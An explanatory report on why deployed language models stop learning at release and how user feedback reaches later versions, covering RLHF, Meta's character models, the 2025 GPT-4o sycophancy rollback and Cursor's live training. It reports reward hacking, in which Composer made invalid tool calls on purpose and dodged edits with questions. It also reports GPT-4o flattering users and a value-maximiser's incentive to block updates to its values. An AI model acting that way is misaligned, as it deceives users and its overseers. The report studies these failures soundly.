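# Frozen reward models and the absence of learning from use in deployed language models

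## What did the value learning essays of 2018 ask for, and what is frozen at release?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. How it behaves depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict text, most of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions as an assistant. Part of this second stage relies on a reward, a number that represents how much people would like an answer. The best-known way to produce that number is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions.

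When training ends, the developer saves the model's weights and releases them as a version. That version is frozen, meaning that no further training changes it. A user who tells a chatbot that its answer was wrong may well get a better one, because the complaint is now part of the model's input. But the weights don't change, and the next user gets the same model. The complaint can have a lasting effect on the model's behavior only if the developer collects it, trains on it and releases a new version.

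Few users would think of the absence of learning from use in deployed language models as a decision, but it is hard to reconcile with a proposal about AI safety that is some four years older than ChatGPT. In late 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, began to publish *Value Learning* (2018), a series of essays by Shah and others on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people want. One of its main conclusions was that a system acting for a long time on partial knowledge of what people want needs to keep getting information from them.

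### The car without sensors

*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) opened the series with the more ambitious of its two aims, a system that infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to every possible course of events. If the function captured what people care about, a system more capable than its makers could improve the world more than they could themselves. To find out whether the idea could work even in principle, Shah assumed unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the ability to place a person with false memories in any simulated world and watch what happens. These assumptions set aside some problems that would be serious in practice. A real system might act on its utility function before the function had settled, or it might suffer distribution shift, a difference between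 the situations it learned from and those it meets later.

In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that even unlimited data would not be enough. The reader argued that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so no collection of simulated worlds would yield one complete and consistent utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed, and that the series would argue against the ambitious aim in any case.

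*What is narrow value learning?* (Shah, 2019) describes a more modest aim, which is to produce behavior that people want in some limited domain, without expecting the system to do so in novel circumstances. The simplest method is to imitate a person, which limits the system to that person's level of skill. Learning from preferences can go further, because a supervisor can often judge a performance that she could not give herself. Narrowness is a matter of degree. A program that learns which food someone likes is very narrow, one that helps with that person's life goals is much less so, and a system that behaved well on all possible inputs would be hard to tell apart from one produced by ambitious value learning.

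Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, defined narrow value learning a little differently in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, another essay in the series. Christiano used the term to mean learning people's subgoals and instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else. Christiano thought researchers had been too quick to dismiss this approach, because people working with AI assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans, and help with their short-term goals could then be all they need. Shah thought both definitions referred to the same thing.

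Subgoals change, however, so feedback is needed. Shah made this argument in an essay on human-AI interaction posted on 15 January 2019, so the proposal usually dated to 2018 is in fact slightly later. The essay starts with a car that has to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, a programmer could work out every movement of the wheel and pedals beforehand, given exact knowledge of the weather, the friction along each stretch of road and the movements of all the other cars. In practice, some of that knowledge will be slightly wrong and the errors will compound. An uncorrected error of one degree in the heading would put the car nearly ten kilometres off course after about 560 kilometres, roughly the distance between the two cities. Sensors make the task far easier, because the car only has to detect that it has drifted and steer back.

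Theorems in control theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such systems, make the intuition precise. For many motion tasks, an engineer can build a feedback controller that is guaranteed to reach its goal safely even when an adversary pushes against it, provided the pushes have some maximum strength. Without sensors, the guarantee usually disappears, because nearly every plan fixed in advance can be defeated by some disturbance.

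Shah then applied the comparison to AI. Ambitious value learning corresponds to the plan computed before departure, because the utility function has to give the right answer in circumstances nobody has yet imagined. New data about what people want corresponds to the sensors. The disturbances are changes in people's values and preferences as new technology alters their surroundings. Shah concluded that a system that acts autonomously for a long time and has learned only narrow values must have a feedback mechanism to keep it on track.

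A month earlier, Shah had given a concrete example in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview with Lucas Perry. A system might learn from present-day behaviour that people favour equal votes. If software copies of people later became possible, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. The system would still apply the value as people held it when it learned from them, even though that no longer matched what they would say. Perry asked why the system couldn't keep updating the values as people change. Shah found that broadly reasonable but saw two problems. A system that maximises its current estimate has an incentive to prevent the update, and it may also start irreversible plans before the update arrives. Shah preferred AI that does what people want at the current moment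 and evolves along with them.

Shah asked only that a proposal include some way of taking in what humans want once their circumstances have changed radically. This did not require an explicit mechanism in which human data steers the system every few moments. The feedback could arise because asking people is an effective way of helping them, and the data might even come from a stand-in known to share human values, such as a sufficiently good imitation of a person. Shah was also considering a long period, and spoke of centuries in a reply to a reader. The argument does not obviously cover a chatbot version that serves for a year and answers one question at a time. An agent that works alone for days, in a succession of versions that people rely on for decades, is closer to the sort of system the argument was about.

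The analogy also has a gap, which Shah pointed out. The engineer of a self-driving car knows where Los Angeles is, but people do not fully know what they want from AI. Their feedback is therefore a worse instrument than a speedometer, and part of the problem is to look after the process by which they find out what they want.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

In November 2018, while the first essays of the series were appearing, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) laid out a research programme with a similar starting point. It argued that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want done, so a system should learn a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimise it by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. This is narrow value learning by Shah's definition,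 and language models now get much of their manner from a version of it. But the user's role has changed. The people who supply the comparisons usually do so before release, often as paid labellers, and most of the people who later use the product are not among them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had shown the year before that the method worked. The researchers trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds per judgement. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for most of the tasks. To teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a task nobody knew how to write a reward for, the researchers supplied 900 comparisons in under an hour.

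*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe for language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The developer first trains the text predictor on carefully written questions and good answers until it reliably replies in that form. Then the model writes several answers to the same question, people say which they prefer, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number for a piece of text. Finally, the language model, now called the policy (the model that acts), answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

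People give comparisons because they find them easier to make consistently than marks out of ten. To get from comparisons to a score, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula gives the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose the question is whether cooked rice left out overnight is safe to eat. Answer A advises throwing it away and explains why, while answer B says that reheating will make it safe. The reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if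 the labeller picked B. Training widens the gap between the scores a little if the labeller picked A, and narrows it nearly three times as strongly if the labeller picked B.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. To allow for careless labelling, they also assumed that one response in ten was random. This would lower the 73 per cent to about 71, and it keeps every prediction below 95.

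The last step needs a brake. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the policy's objective as the expected reward plus a correcting term, which is commonly a penalty for straying from the model that training started with. In its usual form the policy maximises the average, over the answers x that it writes, of

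r(x) − β × log[π_new(x) / π_start(x)]

Here π_start(x) is the chance that the starting model would have written answer x, π_new(x) is the chance that the policy now writes it, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the starting model. In the rice example, suppose the starting model gives the safe answer A one time in five and the reassuring answer B the other four. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of A by exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β). It gives A about 40 per cent of the time when β is 1, 65 per cent when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent when β is 0.1.

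With a weak brake, a one-point lead makes the policy almost certain to give the higher-scoring answer, even though the reward model predicted that more than a quarter of labellers would disagree. Here the higher-scoring answer is also the better one for the user. If the reward model had ranked the two answers the wrong way round, perhaps because labellers liked a reassuring tone, the policy would give the dangerous one just as reliably. The general problem is called over-optimisation, which means training against an imperfect reward until the score rises while real quality falls. Lambert treats the risk as built in, since a learned reward is at best a proxy for what people want.

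The formulas also don't include time. Casper and colleagues assume one human, H, whose desires fit one reward function, which the reward model is meant to approximate. They acknowledge that this simplifies reality in several ways. The simplification that matters for Shah's argument is that H never changes, because the disturbances in the car example were changes in H.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran an early test of what happens when feedback stops too soon. Normally, people compared recent clips of the policy throughout its training, though less often as it went on, and the reward model kept learning from their comparisons. In one variant, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, and performance was poor. On the table-tennis game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same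 sequence. The researchers argue that a changing policy reaches situations the early comparisons did not cover, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produces what they call "bizarre behavior". Careless labelling cannot explain the result, because the preferences in this test came from a program that read the real score.

The Pong experiment differs from the case of a frozen chatbot. In Pong, the reward model was frozen while the policy kept changing and moved away from it. Release freezes the policy too, which removes that particular danger. But the users, their questions and the facts the answers depend on keep changing, and the experiment did not test the effects of that kind of drift.

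### What stops changing, and what does not

Developers use a reward model to train a chatbot, and the chatbot generally doesn't consult it when answering users, although the phrase "frozen reward model" suggests otherwise. As Lambert describes the recipe, the policy that reinforcement learning produces is often the model that the company serves, and the reward model is no longer used. Its judgements persist only through their effect on the policy's weights during training. If a developer kept training the reward model on new comparisons every day, nothing would change for users until someone also retrained the policy.

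Some released models never had a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that Lambert credits with a wave of openly published models, trains the language model directly on preference comparisons. The language model's weights are frozen at release whether or not its training used a separate reward model.

The developer's reward design, by contrast, is not technically frozen. It is the set of decisions about what to reward, including who compares the answers and under what instructions, how far caution should count against helpfulness, how strong the brake should be, and which other signals to mix in. Staff can rewrite the instructions to labellers the day after a release, and the new instructions will shape the next version. The range of other signals has grown, and RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training, all the training that follows the initial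 text prediction. Alongside it, Lambert lists rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and judgements by other AI models, some of which work from a written list of criteria for the particular question.

Developers can also make a new version without training a model from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI released a small open model called OLMoE Instruct in the autumn of 2024, and later a second version in which, Lambert reports, only the post-training was new. The average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Such a large change in behaviour, with the initial training mostly the same, suggests how much a developer can change between versions, but it isn't evidence that anyone's complaints guided the change.

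Some deployed systems do run a scoring model during use. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes several answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If the policy from the rice example gave the safe answer one time in five, four drafts would contain at least one safe answer 59 per cent of the time, and sixteen drafts 97 per cent of the time. A scorer that ranks A above B could therefore improve the service a good deal without changing the policy's weights. Many companies also run separate classifiers that score a request or a draft answer for forbidden content and block it if the score is too high. But unless its owner retrains it, a scorer learns nothing from this use and gives the same text the same score, however many users have objected.

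Feedback can therefore change a language model in two ways, which the 2018 argument did not need to distinguish. It can change the system while people are using it, or it can be collected during use and change behaviour only when a newly trained version is released. Companies mostly do the second, which arguably already satisfies Shah. Casper and colleagues note that developers repeat the steps of RLHF in practice, and Shah suggested in the Future of Life Institute interview that a system might keep a learned reward function only for a certain amount of time. A version with a planned successor is fairly close to that. The feedback loop then runs through the company's staff and training runs, which steer the deployed model. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly feedback leads to changes and whether it measures what people want, and the car example can't settle either question.

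This raises two questions. The first is why updating stops at release, given that the field's founding experiments worked best when feedback and training ran together. The reason may be expense, the instability of networks that never stop training, the unreliability of users' reactions, the ease with which hostile users could poison that feedback, or the fact that release reviewers examine one fixed set of weights. The second question is whether learning what people want only from one version to the next is enough to keep a system on track, as the 2018 proposal intended, when the system goes long periods without learning from feedback.

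## How do users' reactions reach the next version of a model?

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can press the thumbs-down button, write a complaint, ask for another answer or leave. Any of these reactions must pass through several steps to affect the next version, and it can be lost at each one. The company must first record the reaction and have the right to train on it. Staff or software then pick it out from millions of others and turn it into training material, usually a comparison between two answers or a reward score. The company trains a candidate model, tests it, tries it on a small share of users and decides whether to release it.

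### What companies may train on

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on consumers' conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out. Opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on chats held in a temporary mode.

Anthropic requires people on its consumer plans to choose whether it can train on their chats. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave them until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they could not keep using Claude without answering. If they agree, Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years. If they refuse, it keeps them for 30 days. As an exception, Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its safeguards team relies on.

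Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to train on chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. When it is off, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. Human reviewers read a subset of the chats Google uses, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which help to train later models. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them from the account.

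A thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote also lets the developer use some of the user's conversations. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. When Keep Activity is off, feedback to Google can include the user's chats from the last 24 hours. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's identity and may train on it. Developers are therefore surest to have the reactions of users who press the buttons, and these users may not be typical.

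Business customers' reactions mostly don't reach the next version of a model. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on inputs or outputs from business customers or from developers who use its API. Anthropic's consumer rules don't apply to its commercial customers. Shah's argument fits best when an agent works for days inside a company, but OpenAI can't train a successor on that agent's mistakes unless the customer opts in.

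### Weekly rounds with paid workers

Anthropic ran a short version of the loop in 2022, with crowdworkers in place of users. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team had noticed its reward models becoming less reliable at high scores. The team thought this was because the early comparisons came from a fairly weak model and so included few examples of very good answers, the kind that reinforcement learning was pushing the policy to produce.

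To fix this, Bai and colleagues gave the workers the best current policy, collected comparisons between its answers, added these to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness. They called the method "online", but noted that they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the same one. In this report's terms, it was correction between versions, about a week apart.

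Bai and colleagues tested whether the fresh data helped by training two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy used only comparisons from the first model, while the other used an even mixture from three stages of the project, including the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. Better labelling might explain some of it, since the pool of workers changed during the project and the researchers suspected that its quality had improved.

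The rounds also became harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted the workers' choice 74 per cent of the time when the answers came from the first model, but only 67 per cent when they came from the weekly policies. As answers improve, choosing between two of them becomes harder for both people and reward models.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta has published a much fuller account, this time with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025, about one every five weeks.

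Meta used conversations with each released version to develop the next. Software removed chats that failed privacy and safety checks and thinned out near-identical prompts. To keep the sample balanced, Meta limited each character to 3 per cent of the conversations. It also required at least a tenth of the sample to be opening turns, because it cared about first impressions. Trained annotators then ranked alternative answers by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote bad answers. Users therefore mostly supplied the situations in which paid annotators judged the model's answers.

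Users' reactions had a smaller role. Meta's team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment, but found that these predictions made poor rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to vote at the end of a chat, when they were saying thanks or good night, which taught the predictor to favour flattery. Meta used only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, to help choose training examples. It did not include them in the reward for reinforcement learning.

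To make a new version, the team had candidate models write several answers to each recent prompt and kept the best one if the reward model scored it highly enough. It trained Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model with 70 billion weights, to imitate those answers. It then used a small round of direct preference optimization to fix urgent safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning against the reward model. Nie and colleagues describe this training as starting from Llama 3.1, not from the version in service, so what is learned from one version seems to reach the next mainly through the accumulated data.

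The reward models also had to be updated. Each time a batch of annotated comparisons came in, the team trained a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It tested every reward model on every batch. The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices in finished conversations that each model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
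|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A reward model was right almost three quarters of the time on batches it had trained on, but little better than chance on the next batch, less than a month and a half later. When annotators judged answers during live conversations, accuracy on unseen batches was even lower, between 50 and 55 per cent. Retraining restored the lost accuracy without harming performance on older batches, which Nie and colleagues attribute partly to keeping the annotators' guidelines consistent.

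This is strong evidence that a reward model becomes outdated when it stops learning, but people's values can't have changed that much between 23 September and 18 October. The answers being compared came from changing models, the product gained features, and examples within a batch probably resemble one another. The table mostly measures distribution shift in the product. The slower drift in what people want, which worried Shah, would add to that shift.

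Before each release, Meta ran a week-long A/B test in which a random tenth of users got the new version and another tenth kept the current one. Meta measured success by breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in the week when a user engaged with the product, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions after launch beat the baseline on both, with the largest gains being 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Some of the improvement came from changes other than user feedback. Adding image generation to the ninth version, for instance, raised breadth by 1.7 per cent over a text-only baseline.

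In a narrower test of the value of recent data, the team ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from the latest version's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. This fits what Bai and colleagues found with crowdworkers, and it gives Meta a commercial reason to keep the rounds short.

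Version 12 was the exception among the eight. It left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent. Before the trial, its win rate against the previous version, as judged by the reward model, was 70.7 per cent on prompts from users, well above the usual range of 50 to 65, but only 43.7 per cent on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the version, which also used unusually many emojis. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treat anything above 65 as a warning. Engagement gains resumed with versions 13 to 15.

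The loop could also fix a specific fault. Many people who wrote to the characters in Hindi got replies in English. The team built training examples from these failures and collected extra comparisons because the reward model was biased towards English answers. On a set of difficult test cases, the rate of wrong-language replies fell from 75 per cent to 1.5 per cent. This is close to what Shah asked for, since users ran into a problem and a later model behaved differently. In this case, it was clear what users wanted. Engagement is a less reliable guide, because people can spend longer with a character without being better off.

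### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o went through every step of this path and still went wrong. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made and reviewed such updates. Staff followed the standard training method, with rewards from several sources that covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users liked it. They tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one candidate.

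The April candidate combined changes to how OpenAI handled user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right).

The primary signal can lose influence without becoming less accurate. In a made-up example, a frank answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and predicted thumbs 0.1, the frank answer wins by 1.8 to 1.2. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 1.6 to 1.4. The primary signal ranks the two answers correctly in both cases, but in the second the policy learns to flatter. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

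It is unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes may have contributed, and that memory of past chats made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are more definite, reporting that teams inside the company traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Their New York Times report, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Neither account mentions a test in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs reward.

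The candidate, known inside the company as HH, generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. But some of the expert testers, who talked to each new model to judge how it came across, said it felt slightly off.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and that it set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more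 weight than a few people's impressions.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. In the public release note, which the technology site BGR reproduced, OpenAI promised "subtle changes to the way it responds" and didn't mention a new reward. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

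By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the two versions and found that the old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. The new wording was a stopgap that could reduce the flattery within hours but did not change the model's weights.

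On 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 April that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

OpenAI promised to change both how it used feedback and how it reviewed models before release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account of 2 May, it added sycophancy tests to the release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B results looked good. Some updates would go first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback. The company also said it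 would announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations. It now describes minor updates publicly, such as a May 2026 change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in its *Model Release Notes*.

### The signal and the speed

The weakness in the thumbs signal also affected OpenAI's A/B test, which looked at thumbs votes, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers have improved. Meta's trial of version 12 was a better check, because the training reward came mostly from annotators while the trial measured how much people used the product. At OpenAI, a few expert testers noticed the fault, and then users complained in public. Staff had to read and weigh these comments, which could not be fed into the thumbs reward.

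Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI acknowledges and studies of what users reward also suggest. If OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o on these votes every few hours, as the company behind the coding tool Cursor has done with its users' reactions, it would probably have produced a flattering model sooner.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the HH update, and most users had the earlier version, GG, back within five days of getting HH. But a rollback only loads weights saved earlier. GG dated from late March, so nothing users said about HH affected it. GG was also rather sycophantic. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which the same report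 describes as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking, became the default in August, more than three months after the rollback.

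## Has any deployed model kept learning from its users?

Some deployed models have kept learning from their users, but only in narrow products. The clearest cases come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November, but the work on live learning predates the sale. Cursor's engineers trained two models on users' reactions and put new weights into service several times a day. Each set of weights was frozen while in service, but for a few hours at most, and nobody had to wait for a named release, so this counts as correction during use.

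### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and if it is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. They need 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy new weights and collect enough reactions for another round of training. At that pace, each checkpoint handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests before it is replaced. By contrast, Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 comparisons in total from their weekly rounds with crowdworkers.

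Cursor's engineers wanted Tab to make fewer unwanted suggestions. A smarter model would not be enough, because the code on the screen sometimes doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and in those cases the tool should suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, handled this with a filter. A programmer who reverse-engineered Copilot in 2022 found a small separate model that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. This filter hid bad suggestions without changing the language model, whereas Cursor trained Tab itself to avoid making them.

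Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is above zero exactly when p is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so a model trained to maximise this reward shows the first and withholds the second. The threshold equals the penalty for a rejection. To raise it to 40 per cent, the engineers would set the reward to 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

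The training method explains why the updates come so fast. Cursor uses a policy gradient, which lets the model vary its suggestions at random, then makes the ones that earned reward more likely and the others less likely. If s is the state of the user's code, a the model's action and r the reward, the direction in which to change the weights is the average of

r(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a, and ∇ stands for the change in that quantity as each weight changes. The average has to run over actions that the current weights produced. After a single update, all the suggestions collected so far come from the old weights, and the engineers need fresh on-policy data. They can get it only by giving the new weights to users, which makes deployment a step in the training algorithm.

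The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the new model would show 79 and users would accept 32 per cent of them, again about 25, while the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54. On this reading, Tab mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is a fairly modest kind of learning, though it helps users who are trying to concentrate.

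### Composer and its two reward hacks

Composer is a more ambitious model, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Cursor announced live training for it in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that coding agents train mostly in simulated copies of a programmer's computer. Engineers can simulate the computer quite well, but not the person using it. Training on real sessions removes the need to guess how that person would react.

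In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from these sessions, turns the responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that the new checkpoint is not significantly worse on any of them. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the next cycle starts. The whole process takes about five hours. As with Tab, this speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which Jackson and colleagues say also lowers the risk of over-optimisation.

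Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B trial among people who let the editor choose a model for them. Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are small, and Cursor does not report how long the trial ran or how many users took part. The first two measures are also similar to the reactions that the training rewarded. OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness. Still, keeping a piece of code is a more considered judgement than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, although programmers also keep code with bugs they have not noticed.

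Composer twice learned to earn reward in ways its designers had not intended. The model often has to call tools, for instance to open a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, presumably because it seemed like useless data. An invalid call could therefore never earn a negative reward, while a genuine attempt that failed could. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

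The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Such questions are useful when a request is vague, but the reward never made an edit more attractive than another question. Cursor says that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing stabilised.

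Both faults involve a reward like Tab's, which also gives zero for doing nothing. This suited Tab because users often wanted no suggestion, but it let Composer avoid difficult tasks without a penalty. Meta had the opposite problem with its AI characters, where the thumbs-up predictor undervalued clarifying questions. Neither company's first formula captured how a question's helpfulness depends on the request.

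Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't getting done. The researchers treat each hack as a bug report, and argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. In both incidents, it didn't. Users' irritation may have helped reveal the problems, but it didn't fix them by itself. More training on the old reward would have produced more broken calls and fewer edits.

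Cursor therefore had two kinds of learning at different speeds. The policy changed every few hours without anyone deciding what it should learn from a particular user. The rules that turned reactions into rewards changed only when engineers saw a problem, worked out its cause and rewrote them. This matters for Shah's proposal, which concerned knowledge of what people want. Composer would adapt to some changes in taste automatically. If programmers began to delete long comments, edits with long comments would survive less often and Composer would write fewer of them. But if programmers came to want code that a colleague could review easily, and the reward measured only whether code survived, someone at Cursor would have to notice and change the reward.

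### Learning from the user's own correction

An acceptance or rejection shows whether a programmer wanted a suggestion, but not what would have been better. Programmers often type the better version themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion tool at Tencent Cloud that uses what they type. When the tool makes a suggestion, it records the code just before and just after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, then treats the text now between the two recorded pieces as the right answer. A language model trims this text to the line or function call the programmer needed at the time, and automatic checks remove unreliable examples.

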